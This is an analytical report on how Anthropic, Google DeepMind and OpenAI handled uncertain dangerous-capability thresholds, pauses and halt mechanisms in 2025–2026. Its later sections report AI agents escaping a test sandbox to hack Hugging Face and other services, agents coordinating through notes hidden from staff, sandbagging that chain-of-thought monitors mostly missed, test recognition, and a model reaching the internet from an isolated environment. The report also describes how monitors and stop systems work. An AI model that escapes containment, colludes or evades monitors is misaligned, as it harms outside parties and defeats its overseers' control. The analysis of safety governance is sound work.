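By February 2026 these problems had undermined part of the reasoning behind Anthropic's policy. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a public event, which it could use to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some of them, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

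Anthropic gave biology as its main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but conceded that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

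The evidence about a model could stay inconclusive for a long time. Quick tests are easier than the real task, so models pass them well before they become dangerous, while proving danger takes months of laboratory work or a disaster. Several generations of models may appear in that time. Meanwhile, the outcome depends more on how the company handles inconclusive results than on the results themselves.

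### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Under a rule-in standard, a company acts only once the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, like Anthropic's, it acts unless the evidence shows that the model has not crossed it. Both standards lead to the same decision when a model fails every capability test or has plainly helped someone build a weapon. Between those extremes, the same evidence requires action under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard.

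The choice also affects how hard a company looks for evidence. If extra safeguards apply only once a danger has been shown, the company can keep selling while the question stays open, so it has little commercial reason to pay for a definitive study. It has more reason to produce good evidence if the safeguards apply until the danger has been ruled out. Requiring proof of danger is also risky. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA's managers put engineers in the position of having to prove that a launch was unsafe.

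Rule-out standards become harder to meet as quick tests saturate. A company that insists on strong evidence of safety won't be able to clear any new model, and "cannot rule out" will become a routine label. The phrase was news when OpenAI used it for Astra in August 2026, but it wouldn't be by the tenth time. The company will also be tempted to clear models on thinner evidence than it once required. Anthropic has met the first problem in biology and the second in AI research.

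### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic began preparing for an unclear result before it had one. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to be released under ASL-2, the company's baseline protections. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. After the launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections to be working by the time they were needed, and it expected the first version to have faults.

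The next model, Claude Opus 4, clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, including those on acquiring viruses, and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved more modestly, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for that model.

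Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but it could not do so for Opus 4, and it judged that a firm answer would take more study. It had not determined that the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold. It released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards active, and its May 2025 announcement, whose opening Longterm Wiki reproduces, called their use "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

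The safeguards were substantial. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways past them. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

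A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards were the same in both cases. On a plain reading, Anthropic's rule-out standard already obliged it to act, so calling the step "precautionary" makes it sound more voluntary than it was.

By stating only that it was in doubt, Anthropic could protect Opus 4 without claiming that the model could help amateurs make weapons. That claim would have been alarming and hard to take back. This is the strongest practical argument for a rule-out standard, because the engineers could switch on the classifiers before the scientists had settled the facts. But the question was still unresolved nine months later, when Anthropic used biology as its example of ambiguity.

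### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind tries to deal with doubt through early warnings. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes alert thresholds as a way to flag that the company's models may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the company investigates an alert and still can't be sure a model is below that level, it labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards accordingly.

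Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off Google DeepMind's cybersecurity alarm, followed by 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's disclosures, shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro set it off too. Each time, Google DeepMind found that the model had not reached the critical level. The alarm is not much use for tracking how close a model is to that level, because it gives the same signal for models with very different abilities. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the company's main hacking test, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 about three months later. Google DeepMind had added a harder set of 13 challenges by then, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, which left some room to measure its successors.

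Deep Think reached the biological and chemical alert in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released the model with extra safeguards while it continued to study whether the model had also reached the critical level. In November the company reported that it could not rule this out at first, but that further analysis had confirmed the model was below that level. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had not reached even the alert, even though it did better on some biology tests.

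Google DeepMind had changed its definition of the critical level between August and November. In August, the level covered significant help to a poorly resourced attacker, resulting in a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it covered help that would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind considers the new version better matched to real-world harm, and it may well be right, since a model can know a lot of biology without making an attack more likely. But outsiders can't check, because the company keeps the details of its threat scenarios secret to avoid helping attackers. They can see only that the warning stopped after the company changed the definition. Google DeepMind did keep its safeguards in place.

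Since April 2026, the framework has allowed the company to respond to an alert by "updating the alert threshold" if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious. But it also allows an alert to end with a higher threshold and no new safeguards, based on analysis that the company admits will often be partly subjective.

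### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

A model would reach AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests for this threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to decide whether the model had reached it. The company included people in general research and infrastructure jobs because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate.

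The key question was whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

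Some of the five who gave positive answers had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. This reduced the number of positive answers to zero out of 16.

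The staff also said that the model struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, lost track of large codebases and lacked "taste", meaning that it missed simple solutions. Yet they estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed the model in a "gray zone". It also wrote a report on the danger that the model might sabotage the company's work, to the standard required above the threshold. As with Opus 4, Anthropic did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, without concluding that it had.

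METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw no chance would have given the same answer. The survey's title and opening lines presented it as a way to help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might nudge people toward low answers. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge a model's effect on their work, because developers in its own experiments had been poor at it.

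METR worried about the follow-up as well, since Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied danger. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think staff had come under strong pressure, so it rated the problem as minor. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. The accurate result was that 15 of 16 put the chance below half and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

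METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from research automated by Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer, but the best evidence for it came after the release. A company deciding whether to halt a training run doesn't have months of public use to draw on.

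The choice of 50% is a more basic problem than the small sample. Anthropic was supposed to rule out that the model had met the threshold, but it asked its staff a question suited to showing that the model had met it. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can replace a researcher has not ruled that out. Mowshowitz thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct but that the system for making the decision had "broken down". In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

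### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory offers a way to choose the level of confidence instead of defaulting to 50%. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Let F be the company's loss from a false alarm, in which it declares that a safe model has crossed the threshold, and let M be the harm from a miss, in which it fails to declare a dangerous one. Staying silent has an expected loss of p × M, and declaring has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Declaring has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F/(F + M).

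Suppose that failing to pause for a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as pausing for a safe one. Pausing is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. But most of the harm from a misused model would fall on people outside the company. If the company counts only the fiftieth that it would bear itself, the two mistakes count equally and the threshold rises to 50%.

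Before testing the model, staff might think there is a 10% chance that it is over the threshold. Their test detects 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 70% of safe ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 270 of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 360 flagged models, or 25%, would be dangerous. Of the 640 cleared models, 10 would be dangerous, or about 1.6%.

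| | Chance that the model is over the threshold | Decision with a 2% bar | Decision with a 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | Declare | Do not declare |
| Positive result | 25% | Declare | Do not declare |
| Negative result | 1.6% | Do not declare | Do not declare |

The same positive result triggers a pause for one decision-maker and not the other, although they agree about the evidence. No result from this test can trigger a pause at the company with the 50% bar. Even a second positive result, from an equally good and fully independent test, would raise the probability only to 50%. Real tests are rarely independent, since two biology exams, for example, tend to share the same weaknesses.

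The decision-maker with the 2% bar would declare without any test, so the test is useful only because it might clear the model, and it can easily lose that ability. If its sensitivity slips from 90% to 87%, perhaps because staff used a mediocre scaffold, the probability of danger after a negative result is just above the bar. If dangerous models sandbag well enough to halve the sensitivity, that probability is 8%. Improvements in the models can have the same effect, because the test can no longer clear a model once the initial estimate exceeds about 12%. A cautious company can therefore become unable to rule out a danger even though it has no proof that the danger is real.

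The numbers are illustrative, and a company's actual bar could be higher or lower. Executives may care about harm to strangers or fear lawsuits and regulation, either of which would lower it. The loss from a false alarm, F, also depends on what a declaration requires. Anthropic found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, which keeps F small and makes it easy to act while still uncertain. Stopping a major training run costs far more. If F rose to 50 in the example, the bar would be 50% even for someone who counted all of the harm. Anthropic's willingness to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that they were needed is therefore weak evidence that it would have stopped training on the same test results.

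## What did OpenAI do when Astra might have crossed its highest threshold?

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, around the time it found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It continued part of Astra's development and released the model 27 days after announcing the finding. Some of the halts had begun earlier, because other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems in July.

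### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, on hacking problems. In an incident that did not involve Astra, the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an attempt to score higher on the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents also hacked four other services. They had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

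According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. Engineers fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

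By July 30, Sam Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown had therefore begun before OpenAI reached any conclusion about Astra.

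### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that Astra might have crossed its highest threshold, after a few days of test results showed large advances in hacking and programming. It published the conclusion the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

The halt OpenAI announced on August 7 was narrow. It paused internal activities involving Astra "that do not yet meet" its strengthened security requirements, so any training run that already met them could continue. OpenAI did not say how many runs did. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to sell the model.

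On August 18, OpenAI disclosed two larger halts. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run resumed on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The table combines OpenAI's accounts of August 7, August 18 and September 1.

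| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in | Job by job |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | After the break-in; exact dates unpublished | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Date unpublished | August 28 |
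| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | August 7 | Job by job; a significant number still paused on August 18 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Date unpublished | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing while the largest run was on hold. It also continued Astra work that met the new requirements and kept working on its products for customers.

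The longest of the dated halts probably did little to delay Astra itself. OpenAI said the larger runs it held back were for "future versions of Astra", so it could finish and release the current version in the meantime. It is also unclear whether the largest run had started. OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run. Postponing a run is easier than interrupting one, because the computers can do other work and nobody has to abandon a half-trained model.

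The large run also resumed four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. By September 1, the finding could no longer delay that run, and the safeguards for release were ready. The announcement therefore disrupted OpenAI's plans much less than it would have on August 7.

### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI found that the safeguards on its products had been stronger than those in its own research. Based on retrospective tests, it believes the product safeguards in place in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the August work brought similar protection to training and testing.

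Engineers put jobs that run model-written code into stronger isolation. They changed the network so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet or other internal systems. They also encrypted Astra's saved weights and restricted access to them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), new versions of Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use and had a period of restricted use before the company made them broadly available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first so this work would lose the least time.

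OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and had not covered every run with tools. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

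A model could therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it. That might be soon enough to interrupt a long attack, but it is too slow to prevent a five-minute data theft, so OpenAI still depends heavily on isolation. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, which gives the company a continuing reason to scale it back.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, staff gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target in the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked the target in about 55% of cases at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. In separate office tasks, Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra.

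These results are encouraging, but they cover a small range of situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere. In one set of simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning also showed signs of recognizing the test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Some of Astra's good behavior might therefore depend on recognizing that it is being tested.

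OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of release that Astra was also harder to monitor. Much of the new monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI told both Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in the planted-target test, catching every successful attack. They did not solve the problem of deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI said it probably couldn't catch reliably.

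The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade monitors, and it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's findings came mostly from telling Astra to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. OpenAI went ahead with Astra even though the model's reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behavior than Sol's.

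### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI began with automated tests. Astra scored 100% on a public set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The company suspected this score was inflated, because Astra's training data could have included information about the flaws. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized.

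Staff therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another internal test, based on software like OpenAI's own, Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets and Sol defeated one.

The most persuasive evidence came from work that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra source code, standard research tools and a goal, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It compromised a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then realized that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system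 within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

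OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold. The definition of Critical requires working exploits in "many" hardened systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets. The supervised tests that OpenAI described covered only a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's results gave some reason to doubt that Astra could defeat hardened targets consistently. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which counts in its favor, even though declaring that Astra had reached Critical required little sacrifice by then.

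The company's other ratings were lower. It treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry because the model passed three of four tests for that level, although OpenAI thought two of the tests might be saturated. It rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement. That is a little surprising, because Fortune (2026) reported days after the release that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. But the High level depends on whether the model helps every researcher as much as a strong engineer would, and agents can produce a lot of output that saves researchers little time. Outsiders would need more detail to reconcile the rating with the reported output.

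### The case that OpenAI complied

OpenAI had promised to halt further development at a Critical level of hacking ability until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Axios and Forlini both described the August slowdown as required by the framework.

OpenAI arguably acted before it had to. The instruction to halt applies to models that reach the Critical level, and on August 7 the company knew only that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI has a much weaker duty when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which is to start work on safeguards. By the time the company made a positive finding on September 1, it had defined stricter controls and was using them.

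OpenAI also did more than the most literal reading of its promise required, which was that staff write down the new requirements before the large run resumed. OpenAI says the run resumed only after those requirements "were put in place". None of its August and September announcements relied on the escape clause about less careful rivals, which would have required a public acknowledgment.

### The case that it did not

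OpenAI's rule was to halt development until it had specified the safeguards, with no exception for work that was already secure, but the company continued to develop Astra throughout August. On August 7, it presented its new controls as a way to manage continued development, describing them as steps taken "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely".

OpenAI's August 7 announcement listed isolated testing, restricted network access, encryption and monitoring, so OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then. But the list was short and general, and on August 18 OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear how many of these existed on August 7. If OpenAI had not finished the specification that day, the halt should have covered all of Astra's development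 until the specification was complete.

Outsiders also had no standard for Critical capabilities to compare the new controls with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had almost 16 months to specify this before the Astra finding, and it had expected to update the framework in time.

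OpenAI announced on August 18, eleven days after the finding, that it would rewrite its framework. Axios reported that the company was doing so because models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had been only hypothetical in the document. OpenAI said the new version would bring together its safeguards across training and release, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It was still using the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

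The late rewrite was probably not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise. In practice, it may matter more than the argument about the halt. Staff had to decide what a Critical model required when they already had one that might be Critical and a release depended on their decision. Rules written in 2025 would have been easier to defend, even if some details had turned out to be wrong.

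The 2023 trial version would also have been harder to satisfy. It allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below, and to release it only if that risk was "medium" or below. To release Astra under those rules, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards lowered the risk by two levels. In 2026, it only had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

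If "cannot rule out" triggered the duty to halt, the partial halt of August 7 fell short of the framework's wording; otherwise, OpenAI complied comfortably. The first reading seems better, because OpenAI announced its pause as a response to the finding under the framework. But by late August the company had achieved most of what the rule was presumably for, because it had delayed its largest run until stronger controls were in place. A complete halt on August 7 would have been clearer, but it might also have stopped some of the tests and alignment work that OpenAI needed to judge the model.

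### What caused the halts?

OpenAI has given several explanations. On August 18 it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems.

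Altman gave a third reason. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* summarizes an interview in which he attributed the slowdown to research observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment". His explanation is compatible with the others, since the Hugging Face agents were misaligned. But he was apparently describing a wider set of observations that OpenAI had not published.

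The Astra finding came too late to explain the halts that began in July. TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started, so the two-week pause may have been over, or nearly over, by August 7. The finding clearly explains the pause on Astra work that fell short of the new requirements, and one extension of the monitoring, which from August 7 had to cover every use of Astra with tools. Hugging Face had exposed the weak security, and Astra's abilities made it more dangerous, so either could have justified delaying the large run.

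TechSpot also wondered whether a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. The Sanders post it reproduced is dated August 10, too late to have caused the July halts or the decision about Astra. More general political pressure could plausibly have influenced OpenAI. Meta and Anthropic had disclosed security incidents with their own models, and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

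The Astra case is therefore weaker evidence that pause commitments work than it first appears. OpenAI had just seen its own models attack third parties, and its engineers already had security work to finish before training could safely resume. The threshold gave them another reason to wait and probably made the requirements for Astra stricter. These events don't show whether OpenAI would have held back its largest run because of test results alone.

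### What OpenAI has not published

The public can see most of the technical evidence but very little of how OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI wrote that an internal report informed both its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. It published a summary of the report but not the recommendation, so the public can't tell whether the group supported the launch without reservation, attached conditions, or opposed it.

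That statement also covers only the launch. OpenAI has not said whether the group recommended the August halts or approved the restart of the large run, and it has not described the board's part in any of these decisions.

OpenAI said in August that before restarting, it would use smaller runs to study how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The new requirements were in place by August 28, but OpenAI also did not publish a passing score or the results of the smaller runs, so readers can't check how much evidence of alignment it had asked for or whether it got it.

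OpenAI has not said how long the delay was or how much it cost. Its August announcement refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate leaves out the idle training runs and any lost sales. Without OpenAI's original schedule, outsiders cannot tell how many days the finding delayed Astra's release.

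### Reactions

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, saw the pause as a positive sign that could guide how companies handle future safety concerns. She argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

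This is a sensible way to judge a pause, and it means that what OpenAI established during the 27 days matters more than how long the pause lasted. OpenAI has a good case on isolation, which engineers can test directly. Its case on alignment is less complete because it did not publish the standard it applied before restarting the large run and Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman was less sure that the effort would last, and he expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

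Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was more critical of OpenAI's earlier practices. He told Fortune that closely watching the logs of AI agents was "101 of agent monitoring". On this view, some of the August safeguards were basic and overdue, and OpenAI deserves only limited credit for stopping to install them.

Days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report in which it concluded that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios called the contrast between the companies "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings at the time. They had different models and different security problems, so the contrast does not show that either was wrong.

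A few days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

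## How is a halt carried out, and what ends it?

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. The halt lasted until October 1. A security incident prompted it, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop if a model crossed a capability threshold. But it does show, in unusual detail, how an AI company stops and restarts work.

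That day, people on call at OpenAI had to stop the job in which the model was running, and someone with authority over the research program had to decide whether other jobs had the same weakness. OpenAI was slow to stop the job, but it stopped the program quickly.

### Stopping one job

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown of the run failed, so it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

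OpenAI already had a rule for this situation, which it set in August. Alerts about a likely violation of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. This applies a rule-out standard to a single job, because the teams don't have to prove that the model is doing harm before they pause it. Nuclear plants also use preset deadlines for shutting down.

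The deadline makes stopping easier for the people on call. September 20 was a Sunday, and an engineer who stops an expensive run on a Sunday without asking an executive may worry about being wrong. The rule gives that engineer a procedure to follow. It also involves the research team, whose members know the job best but have the most to lose from stopping it.

A model that reaches the internet from a closed environment has probably violated a critical boundary. If OpenAI's system classified the alert as such a violation, staff should have paused the run within about 48 minutes of the model's first unauthorized contact, even if the 30-minute limit began only when someone acknowledged the alert. They took up to 168 minutes, perhaps because they assumed the automatic shutdown had worked or because they were investigating. An automatic stop that fails without notifying anyone can be worse than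 having none, because people who know they must stop the run themselves are less likely to wait.

OpenAI had improved much more at detecting problems than at responding to them. Before the Hugging Face break-in, its agents had exchanged notes for months without employees knowing. In September, the company noticed a problem within 15 minutes, then took ten times as long to end it.

### The central stop

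OpenAI described a new mechanism for stopping research jobs in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now manages these jobs through a central system called Control Room. The models in a job stop producing output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The delay occurs because the computers briefly store the result of each permission check, so a job can keep running the model for a few seconds on an old permission. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

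Cutting off a model's output is enough to stall a reinforcement learning run, because the run soon has no new attempts to score. An earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, doesn't need the model to act, so staff would presumably have to stop it another way.

The stop works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop function into a program. This is probably more important than the 35 seconds, because researchers write many programs in a hurry, and a company that relies on every program to respond to a stop order will eventually have one that doesn't.

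Frontier research jobs also lose their model output if Control Room itself breaks down. Engineers call this design fail-safe, because a fault leaves the system stopped. But an ordinary technical fault can interrupt valuable work. Researchers who lose a day to a fault may ask for an exemption, and each exemption OpenAI granted would weaken the protection.

Speed matters more in research than it might in a consumer product. OpenAI gave the example of a team of 10,000 agents that it assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team of that size does about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds, and 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours.

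However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. The new system would have saved hours on September 20 if staff spent most of that day trying to stop the run, but very little if they spent it deciding whether to stop. OpenAI also has jobs stop automatically when the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, but the stop that failed in September was also automatic. The company can best show that the replacement works by regularly using it on real jobs and publishing how long they took to stop. Even a perfect stop cannot recall data that a model has already sent, or end a program it has started on somebody else's computer.

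### Stopping the rest of the program

OpenAI also stopped work that was unrelated to the incident but might have the same weakness. TechSpot reported that the halt covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that can improve itself, described the halt more broadly. He wrote that "all inference" for those models, meaning any running of them to produce output, "remains stopped" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). He probably meant work inside OpenAI, not use by customers, since the company later announced that it had resumed training and internal use.

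The public learned of the halt on September 25. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision on that day, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving its agents. But OpenAI's November account dates the halt from September 20, and Carroll's word "remains" fits the earlier date. The halt had therefore probably lasted five days before OpenAI told anyone outside the company. OpenAI resumed training and evaluation on October 1, and the public learned of this about three weeks later, when KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported an announcement on October 23.

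It is unclear who ordered the wider halt or approved the restart. The on-call teams can pause an activity, but a halt across the program affects people who don't report to them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions on safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage of a model's development, which would allow a restart that the group never examined.

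OpenAI decided not to resume the run in which the incident occurred and planned a fresh run with additional alignment improvements. Starting over wastes the computing power already used, but it makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If getting around a restriction had helped the model score well, the habit could be in its weights, and better network controls would not remove it. Resuming other runs after fixing the network is easier to justify, provided staff have checked them for the same behavior.

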